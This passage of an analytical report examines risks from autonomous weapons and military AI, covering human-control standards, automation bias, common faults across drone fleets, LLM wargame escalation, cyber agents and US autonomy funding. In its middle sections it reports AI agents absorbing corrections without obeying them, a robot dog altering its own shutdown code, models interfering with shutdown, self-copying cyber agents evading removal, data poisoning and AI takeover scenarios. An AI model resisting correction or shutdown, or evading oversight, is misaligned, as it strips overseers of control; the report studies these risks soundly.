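Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", under which people must be able to understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which is about military AI more broadly, says this control must cover the speed and scale of operations, so that users can mentally handle them. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows a commander to exercise that judgment before launch, by deciding where a weapon may operate and what it may attack.

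If the link is jammed, a strict reading of meaningful human control forbids the attack because nobody can stop the weapon any more. A looser reading allows it if people set tight limits in advance. The American standard can permit the attack if the commander judged those limits acceptable before launch. The two standards could therefore lead to the same decision about a one-minute flight over empty sea but different decisions about an hour-long flight over a town.

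The operator with 20 drones clearly fails the Human Rights Watch test, because three seconds is too short to weigh a decision about killing. The American standard doesn't automatically rule out the arrangement, but an army that relies on three-second approvals to show human judgment has poor evidence of it.

Scholars also disagree about how much power to intervene is enough. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, lists proposals that range from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks to direct control "at all times". Winter prefers the stricter proposals, but they would remove most of the military advantage of autonomy, so armies that expect jamming are hard to persuade.

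### Whether the supervisor would notice

A person with plenty of time may still accept a machine's mistake. Psychologists call this automation bias, and experiments have found it in several settings.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch a set of gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

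People can over-trust a robot even after seeing it fail. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and co-authors, a robot guided 26 people to a room, and half of them watched it perform badly on the way. The researchers then set off a smoke alarm. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the door they had entered.

In two experiments published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and co-authors had participants judge whether briefly displayed images showed enemies or civilians, then decide whether to fire in a simulated drone mission. A robot also gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their judgement in most cases. As a hypothetical example, if someone is right 70% of the time alone, hears a random contrary opinion half the time and gives way in 60% of those cases, their accuracy falls to 58%.

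The participants weren't trained soldiers, and no lives were at stake. Experience might help. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and found that over-reliance on AI was most common among people who knew a little about it and levelled off among those who knew more. But the Patriot crews were trained, and they still acted on an incorrect symbol when they fired.

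Imperfect supervision still helps, because a supervisor who catches half of a weapon's mistakes halves the harm. But these results mean that an army can't treat human approval as an independent check unless it has measured how often its operators reject bad advice. It could do that by adding known errors to training exercises and counting how many the operators catch.

### AI agents that accept an order without obeying it

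A supervisor who notices a mistake still has to correct it. A simple drone either receives the recall command or doesn't, but Sahoo (2026) argues in *The Controllability Trap* that AI agents built on language models can interpret an order, replan around it and carry on much as before. Sahoo calls this "correction absorption" and proposes measuring it by dividing the change in the agent's behaviour by the change the operator intended. A score of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a score near 0 means the agent acknowledged the correction but barely changed its behaviour.

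This is one of six measures in the framework. The others track whether the agent understands its instructions as the operator meant them, how far its beliefs differ from the operator's, how much irreversible action it has taken, how recently the two synchronised, and what share of a group still responds properly. Sahoo converts each measure to a scale where higher is better and uses the lowest score as the overall "Control Quality Score".

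In an imagined mission, an enemy feeds eight surveillance drones false data about a target. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The lowest of the six measures falls to 0.58, which restricts the whole group to reversible actions. The average of the six is 0.78, which would have been too high to trigger that restriction. The commander then resets the faulty drone's beliefs, and control recovers.

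Under Sahoo's framework, an agent that misses a scheduled synchronisation because its link is jammed may take only reversible actions until contact returns. Firing a weapon is irreversible, so the agent would have to hold fire. The restrictions operate outside the software that the agent can influence, which is a sensible precaution given that Palisade's robot dog changed its own shutdown code.

The mission is an illustration rather than an experiment, and nobody has yet calibrated the thresholds. Sahoo acknowledges that the extra monitoring could overload operators, which would be a serious drawback when they already have only three seconds per decision. An enemy could also feed the system misleading data to lower the score and put working drones into a restricted mode. The framework mainly adds a way to test whether corrections work during a mission, instead of assuming that a control that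 worked in the laboratory still works after hours of contact with an enemy.

### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

All of these objections to machines leave out how badly people perform. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing.

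The roboticist Ronald Arkin used cases like this in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* to argue that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he didn't claim they would do so perfectly. A soldier has a reason to fire before he is sure, because he may die if he hesitates, but a robot can wait because losing it costs only money. A robot also doesn't feel fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also cited an official survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants.

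Later authors have made similar claims about modern AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) says it could reduce misidentified targets and unintended harm to civilians. The paper offers no measurements, and no public data compare the error rates of autonomous weapons and soldiers in the same conditions. The best evidence that a learned policy can outperform people comes from Waymo's taxis, which operate where nobody is trying to deceive them.

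Arkin's argument is plausible for some tasks, such as judging whether an aircraft is climbing, where a machine may well do better than a tired sailor. The argument is weaker for tasks that depend on understanding people, such as recognising that a man with a rifle is surrendering. It also holds only if training has given the robots the objective their makers intended.

A machine with a lower error rate than people can still cause more harm in total if it carries out more attacks. Suppose people attack the wrong target in 2% of 1,000 engagements, or 20 times. If machines halve the error rate but carry out 5,000 engagements in the same time, they will attack the wrong target 50 times. Similarly, Human Rights Watch warns that when AI helps people choose targets, it allows attacks at a speed and scale that can make proper precautions impossible.

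Armies can get some of the accuracy Arkin hopes for without letting the machine decide to fire. Mishra and colleagues mention systems that look for civilians and pause an attack when they detect a risk. If such a system is wrong, the usual result is a missed target, and a person can look again. It would still need testing, since an operator who trusts it may stop looking for civilians himself.

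## How far the harm could spread

A single rogue weapon can do only as much damage as its fuel and ammunition allow. The harm would go far beyond an ordinary weapon accident only if the failure spread to other machines or provoked people into a wider war. There is good reason to expect a fault shared by a whole fleet to cause this wider harm, and some evidence that escalation could. The evidence that an AI could take command of robotic armies is very thin.

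### The limits of one machine

An autonomous weapon still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance after humans lose control of it. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, conclude from this that a single platform going rogue would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. A small loitering munition is the clearest example, because it carries one warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. An automatic warship gun can do more damage, but it stops when its magazine is empty.

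A single mistaken attack can kill hundreds of people, as the one by the USS Vincennes did, but that is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. The third premise requires only more harm than an ordinary weapon accident causes.

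The argument also assumes that nobody resupplies the rogue weapon, so logistics limits the damage only once people know that something is wrong. If a reusable drone sometimes mistakes buses for launchers and its owners haven't noticed, they will keep refuelling and rearming it.

### One fault in a thousand copies

An army seldom buys just one drone. Suppose it launches 1,000 and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the army should expect one failure per mission. If all the drones share a fault that has a 0.1% chance of appearing on a mission, and every drone fails when it does, the expected number is also

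1,000 × 0.001 = 1

But the two fleets carry very different risks:

| | Drones fail independently | All drones fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The common fault is also harder to find. Independent failures occur on most missions, so engineers soon have examples to study, but the army could fly the whole fleet 300 times and still have a 74% chance of never seeing the common fault cause a failure.

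A common fault matters even if it causes only a small part of the risk. If it accounts for a tenth of each drone's 0.1% risk, the chance of losing the whole fleet on a mission is still 1 in 10,000.

Robots that run learned policies are prone to sharing the same faults because developers install the same weights on every machine. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that every instance of a language model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times measures those biases precisely but doesn't reveal that they are biases. Buying from several suppliers may help less than it seems to. Grey and Segerie point out that companies often build their products on the same underlying model, so an attack on that model puts all of them at risk. They add that an attack developed against one company's model frequently works on others.

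However, identical drones can face different conditions. A fault that appears only in fog won't affect drones flying in sunshine. Language models also choose their answers partly at random. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about international crises, five times each, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. A shared fault will therefore often make every copy more likely to fail, without making them all fail at once. That can still be very serious, because if the fault raises each drone's chance of failure from 0.1% to 20%, about 200 of the 1,000 will fail.

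An army can protect itself by launching its fleet in batches and stopping after the first few failures. This works well against accidents but less well against an enemy who has found the fault, because he can wait until the whole fleet is in the air before triggering it.

### Escalation between opposing forces

A mistake can also spread through the enemy's response. Suppose a drone sinks a patrol boat that its operators never meant to attack. The other side doesn't know it was a mistake and retaliates, and automatic defences on both sides may then exchange fire before anyone can explain. Grey and Segerie compare this to the stock market crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to drive some shares down to one cent before they recovered within minutes. A missile strike can't be reversed the way a stock exchange can cancel trades after a crash. Analysts call the military version a "flash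 war", and *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists it among the risks that people expect from military AI.

No flash war has happened yet, so researchers have used wargames. RAND, an American research organisation, reported one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players commanded the forces of China, the United States and American allies in a future conflict in East Asia, with large numbers of autonomous systems on both sides. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the players' moves.

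Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and then shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

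RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa article puts more weight on two other causes, which slower machines would not have removed. The Americans couldn't tell what the Chinese AI's objective was, and attacking uncrewed vehicles had seemed less serious because nobody would die.

According to the same article, RAND thought escalation was less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side, than when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement was a military disadvantage, because it left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

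This was one game, its outcome depended on who was playing, and neither country had deployed such forces on a large scale. The game is good evidence that this kind of escalation could happen, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

### Wargames played by language models

In later experiments, AI models chose the moves themselves. The results are relevant mainly to systems that might advise commanders or plan operations, because these models are not the software that guides a missile.

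*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations of a 14-day crisis. In each simulation, AI agents ran eight countries and chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. The simulations started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, occasionally to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted it.

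*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the models' responses with those of 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their answers considerably.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between three newer models. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three of the highest levels. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland.

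| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The sample is small. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7% is a single case. Still, no model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, not even a minimal concession. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

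Payne also built accidents into the game. With a small probability, the software replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not detect the change. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the software raised each choice to all-out war. The accidents had this effect because the model had already escalated most of the way. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing how a malfunction could spread.

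League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, got a more peaceful result. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

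League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objective rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge they can't tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or the free choice of moves. Their finding weakens the claim that language models are naturally warlike. It is less reassuring about how armies would use them, because an army that put a model in charge of planning would give it an objective.

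The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is much larger, with 151 scenarios by experts in international relations and 380,560 answers. Half the scenarios were about escalation. In these, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of answers that involved nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

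This looks far milder than Payne's results, but his percentages are for whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a

1 − 0.981¹⁶ ≈ 26%

chance of using them at some point in 16 turns. That is still well below the 64% to 86% in Payne's games. The rest of the gap may come from the way a crisis builds up when each side responds to the other, which single questions can't capture.

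The models' advice also varied in ways that an adviser's temperament shouldn't explain. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate. Three chose them more often when the researchers told them that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

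Together, these experiments give good reason to doubt that a language model would give stable advice in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence that it would start a war, because the results vary so much with the design of the game and people would still have to accept the advice.

### Faulty warnings in a nuclear crisis

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Machines can still influence those decisions, because leaders rely on them for information about what is happening.

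This danger is older than modern AI. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen of Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring satellite data for American missiles (World Economic Forum, 2018). He correctly judged it a false alarm. The computer did not control Soviet missiles, but Petrov's superiors might have acted on its warning if he had reported it as real.

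A false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any month. In a calm month, when the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000, the probability that an alarm is real is about

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

In a crisis, when the chance of a real attack is 1 in 20, it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83%

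A mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon could make a later false alarm from a warning system more dangerous, even if the two systems are not connected. The warning system would be as reliable as before, but leaders would have a much stronger reason to believe the alarm.

AI could also mislead leaders more gradually. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) reports on a study in which RAND considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and was more worried that AI would encourage people to take enormous risks. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes the concern that AI analysis of intelligence and sensor data could convince a country that its nuclear forces are vulnerable. That country would then have a reason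 to put its missiles on higher alert or fire them early, even if the analysis were wrong.

Defense One also describes commanders launching a strike on the advice of an AI assistant that has received false information. An enemy might plant that information. Many of the experts in the 2018 RAND study feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

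Dubber and Lazar find this area less worrying than others, because governments have discussed automated nuclear retaliation since the 1980s and can install physical controls and human overrides. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine will launch a missile by itself. But an override helps only if someone disagrees with the machine, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people often won't. The RAND forecasts rest on expert judgement rather than data about how leaders treat AI advice, so nobody knows how large the added risk is.

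### Cyber agents that need no fuel

Dubber and Lazar stress the limits of physical weapons partly to show that software doesn't share them. They are concerned about military AI cyber agents, programs that plan and carry out hacking operations for a state without human direction. Such an agent doesn't use ammunition, and it might be able to copy itself. If copies were running on computers in many countries, shutting down one data centre would not stop it, and defenders could never be sure they had found every copy.

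They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening to cut these off is a powerful form of coercion. A small country without nuclear weapons might set one up to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. A loss of control could then begin with an agent that is hard to remove and was built to attack infrastructure.

Dubber and Lazar judge whether this is feasible by going through a standard seven-stage description of a cyberattack, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's goal. They find AI tools that can handle the first six stages more or less independently. The tools were weakest at the last stage, deciding how and when to act, and in 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete agent. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents during testing suggest that the gap has since narrowed,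 but they don't show that an agent could spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove it.

Dubber and Lazar argue that networks are an easier environment for AI agents than a battlefield, because computers exchange data in clearly labelled formats that an agent can read without interpreting ambiguous sensor images. This is their reply to the objection that agents are too fragile to work for long without supervision. They also cite two computer worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which did more than $14 billion of damage although neither could adapt to the conditions it encountered.

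The worms are good evidence that harmful software can spread round the world, but they were only a few hundred kilobytes. Dubber and Lazar argue that a large AI model could also spread unnoticed, since thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected in time. That much data is about a million times the size of the worms, and every copy of the model would need powerful hardware to run. Splitting one model across distant computers would slow it down and make it easier to detect. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge these limits but regard them as engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

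Widespread harm from one failure is more plausible with cyberweapons than with drones, provided that the agent can copy itself. It would involve robots only if an agent got into the networks that command them.

### An AI that commands robotic forces

In the most extreme version of the third premise, a highly capable AI takes over an army's robots and uses them against people. It would first need a goal that controlling the robots would serve, and would have to pursue that goal for months. Models in tests so far have done much less, exceeding their instructions or interfering with shutdown during a single task.

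The AI would also need access to many machines. It could break into their networks, or an army might already have put it in charge of them. It would then have to hide its intentions or defeat people who were still armed.

Even then, it would face the same limits as a single drone. A force of 10,000 loitering munitions can make 10,000 attacks, after which someone has to build more. Aircraft and ground robots need fuel, spare parts and repairs, and people do most of this work. An AI would have to deceive, pay or threaten those people, or control enough robots to run the factories and depots without them.

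Dubber and Lazar summarise the arguments of several well-known writers who find some kind of AI takeover plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that an AI far more intelligent than people would pursue its own goals regardless of human welfare unless its makers had specified those goals precisely. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that nobody could contain such an AI once it existed, so control measures had to come first. Dubber and Lazar object that arguments like these show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't explain how the AI would cause the damage.

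Jan Kulveit and co-authors suggested a slower route in 2025, in which AI outperforms people in one role after another and human influence over the economy and government gradually declines. This route partly avoids the problem of supply, because an army might choose to automate its depots, repair shops and factories if machines did the work better. No AI would then have to seize them.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought directly between great powers might contribute to a loss of control over AI. They first hypothesize that armies in such wars will deploy AI systems with flawed objectives because they can't wait for safer ones. They also suggest that a state worn down by a long war might let AI take over intelligence, coordination and command from people it can no longer spare, which would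 give a flawed system more information and power. They expect failures in a war zone to be hard to correct, because outsiders may not see what happened or be able to prove that an AI caused it, and there may be no safe way to reach the machines that need shutting down.

Kempkey and colleagues raise serious objections to each hypothesis. Commanders may prefer slower, more predictable systems because a failure in battle could be disastrous. AI could strengthen a weak government's record-keeping and supervision instead of replacing its officials. Satellite images and AI analysis may make war zones easier to observe.

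Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their paper, say there is little direct evidence of how conflict affects it, and decline to estimate probabilities. They also report that nobody has yet observed swarms in operational use that select and attack targets without human input. By 2025 some Ukrainian units were using groups of drones that coordinated an attack among themselves, but a human operator still chose the target. All three hypotheses depend on the warring parties obtaining AI systems far more capable than the software in those drones, and Kempkey and colleagues do not predict when that might happen.

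## How government money changes the risk

Public money can make autonomous weapons more dangerous or safer, depending on what it buys. A government that pays for many more of them should expect more unintended engagements, unless each weapon also becomes more reliable. There is much less evidence that public funding makes any single machine more likely to go rogue. The United States publishes the most detail about its plans, but Congress has not provided most of the money reported in recent headlines.

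### What the Pentagon has asked for and received

A budget request is only a proposal. Congress has to appropriate the money by law. The Pentagon then obligates it, usually by signing a contract, and pays as the contractor does the work.

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy for fiscal 2026, the first year it gave this spending its own section, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Most of this, $9.4 billion, was for aircraft, with $1.7 billion for surface boats, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground systems, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The total includes aircraft that people fly remotely, so not all of it is for autonomous weapons. Sherman (2025) found no single programme behind the total in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding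 across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, which makes the spending hard to trace.

The request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, was far larger. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that it would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a little-known office that tests drones with American commandos, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The new figure is 242 times the old one and exceeds the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps.

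Much of this would not buy weapons that choose their own targets. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion of it:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics under enemy attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

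None of the five headings is for testing, although they may fund some. The missing $1 billion is probably the part the administration put in the regular budget. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration wanted the $53.6 billion to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority.

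Congress has agreed to very little of this. A House committee approved a bill with $1 billion for the DAWG and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Republican appropriators drafted a bill with an additional $3 billion, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes as a way to build more of the drone effort into the base budget. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Pentagon was operating under a stopgap measure that continued 2026 funding levels until 11 December and barred new programmes and faster production, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

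The defence money requested through reconciliation looks unlikely to arrive. The administration asked for $350 billion, but the House's budget resolution allowed only $60 billion, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that the effort appeared to have hit a dead end.

The Pentagon can commit money quickly once Congress provides it. A 2025 reconciliation law gave it $152.4 billion for defence of all kinds. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that officials had obligated only half of it almost a year later. Yet the Pentagon reported that it had obligated $148.5 billion by the end of September 2026. If both figures are right, it committed about $72 billion within months. The figures don't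 show how much of that went to autonomy.

### A command for autonomous warfare

In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put nearly all of the Pentagon's drone and autonomy work, including the DAWG, under one manager. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, with its own budget and powers to buy equipment. An interim effort called Project Agincourt is to prepare the command by 1 October 2027.

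The command is still a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the buying powers may need legislation. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that Agincourt's leaders had issued guidance to speed up the work. The proposed command is separate from the smaller Autonomous Warfare Command that U.S. Southern Command announced in April for one region (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

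Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, which will study future warfare and report by 28 January 2027. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that its leaders are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey, and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Turse (2026) objects in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that this puts contractors in charge of planning the military's future. The objection is reasonable, because Anduril sells the kind of drone the study might recommend. But the project's task is to identify gaps and propose solutions, and it has no announced power to award contracts.

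### What other governments spend

There is no comparable official figure for China or Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose estimates of military spending are the standard reference, doesn't list spending on autonomous weapons separately. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from procurement records that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. That estimate is old and covers much besides weapons.

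| | Closest public figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China | About $314 billion in 2024 (SIPRI estimate) | All military spending |
| Russia | About $149 billion in 2024 (SIPRI estimate) | All military spending |
| Ukraine | About $2.6 billion planned for 2025 | Small attack drones, mostly flown by people |
| European Union | About €7.3 billion for 2021–2027 | All research and development in the European Defence Fund |
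| United Kingdom | More than £4 billion, announced in 2025 | Autonomous systems, over several years |

These figures and the American request cover different things, so they can't be ranked against one another. The European Defence Fund's total also excludes EU countries' national budgets for autonomy.

*Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* places the American request ahead of the entire military budgets of Ukraine, South Korea and Israel. SIPRI's figure for Ukraine in 2024 was about $65 billion, which is higher than the request, so that part of the comparison depends on what one counts. Either way, only about ten countries spend as much on their armed forces in a year as the United States has requested, but not yet spent, for drones.

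### More weapons in use

The Pentagon began its Drone Dominance programme in December 2025 to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion. Hegseth wants to go from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions.

Suppose that a drone which can attack only once has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting something its operators did not mean to attack. An army that uses 5,000 of them should expect

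5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5

unintended engagements. If it uses 340,000, it should expect 34, and a million would produce 100. The drones are no worse than before. To keep the expected number at 0.5 with 340,000 drones, engineers would have to cut the failure rate to 1 in 680,000.

Funding can cause harm this way even if the weapons have no hidden objective, whether they follow fixed rules or have learned their behavior. But the extra weapons cause unintended engagements only if commanders use them, and many of the 340,000 drones may have a human pilot who chooses the target.

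The number of mistaken strikes also depends on which weapons the drones replace, since older weapons hit the wrong targets too. Turse mentions the Tomahawk missiles that levelled an elementary school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. If an army uses a drone in place of a less accurate missile, it could make fewer mistakes, unless low prices lead it to carry out many attacks it would otherwise have skipped.

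### Deadlines and the people who check

Rushing can reduce testing, which is already too limited to rule out rare faults. Hegseth's June memo gave officials 30 days to hire staff for the new drone office and 120 days to submit a plan of its main actions, according to MeriTalk. A careful programme could meet those administrative deadlines, but the Army has a more demanding target. It wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal 2028.

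The Pentagon also plans to test some weapons in exercises and, when possible, in combat to decide which to buy in quantity, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Gabe Murphy, of the watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Turse that the new command's purpose was to cut out oversight by deploying "untested autonomous weapons".

Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, make the opposite case in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They write that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They have a point, since combat exposes a weapon to jamming and decoys that a test range may lack. But a fault that first appears in combat can kill someone, and if the drone has no data link, there may be no record of what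 went wrong. Commanders could also count a drone as a success because it destroyed its targets, without finding out what else it hit.

Independent testers can look for such failures before a weapon reaches the field. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic tests and report on them to lawmakers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, about half of one per cent of the $53.6 billion for drones.

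The armed services still run their own operational tests, but the order left fewer people outside those services to notice a badly designed test or an optimistic reading of the results. The Senate's draft defence policy bill could reduce outside scrutiny further. It would authorise a robotics command with its own operational test authority, so the organisation that wanted a weapon would also test it.

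Ayoub (2026) criticises the wider pattern in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. The report describes the Pentagon spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technology "at breakneck speed" and warns that, without oversight and safeguards, military AI could endanger lives and civil liberties. The Pentagon says the testing cuts remove duplication and get weapons to troops sooner. That doesn't really answer this concern unless the department can show that the remaining staff catch as many faults as before, and it has published no such comparison.

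Some senators who support the technology share part of the worry. Military Times reported that at a hearing in May 2026, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its policy "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy needed updating. He cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran, so he and Ernst may want different updates.

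### Dependence on a few suppliers

A large programme can tie an army to one company's product. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every American combatant command already used Maven, a battlefield display and planning system from the software company Palantir, when the Pentagon moved to give it stable long-term funding. A fault shared across such a system could affect operations in every region. Commanders might also keep using the system after someone found the fault, because they would have nothing to replace it with.

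The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to replace an AI supplier. In May 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin said all the military services were using the company's models, even though the department had named the company a supply-chain risk and told the services to stop using them within two months. The White House then overruled the designation for a contract with the National Security Agency, according to The Cipher Brief. The dispute was about the terms of use, not a fault in the models, but a government that discovered a dangerous fault would have had the same trouble switching.

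Government money can also bring in competitors. The Army is opening more of its programmes to companies outside the traditional defence industry, and DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss* describes common technical standards that the new office is supposed to enforce. Such standards make it easier to replace one maker's part with another's. But they could also lead every maker to install the same autonomy software, and then even drones that looked different would share its faults.

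### Rivals and the race to finish first

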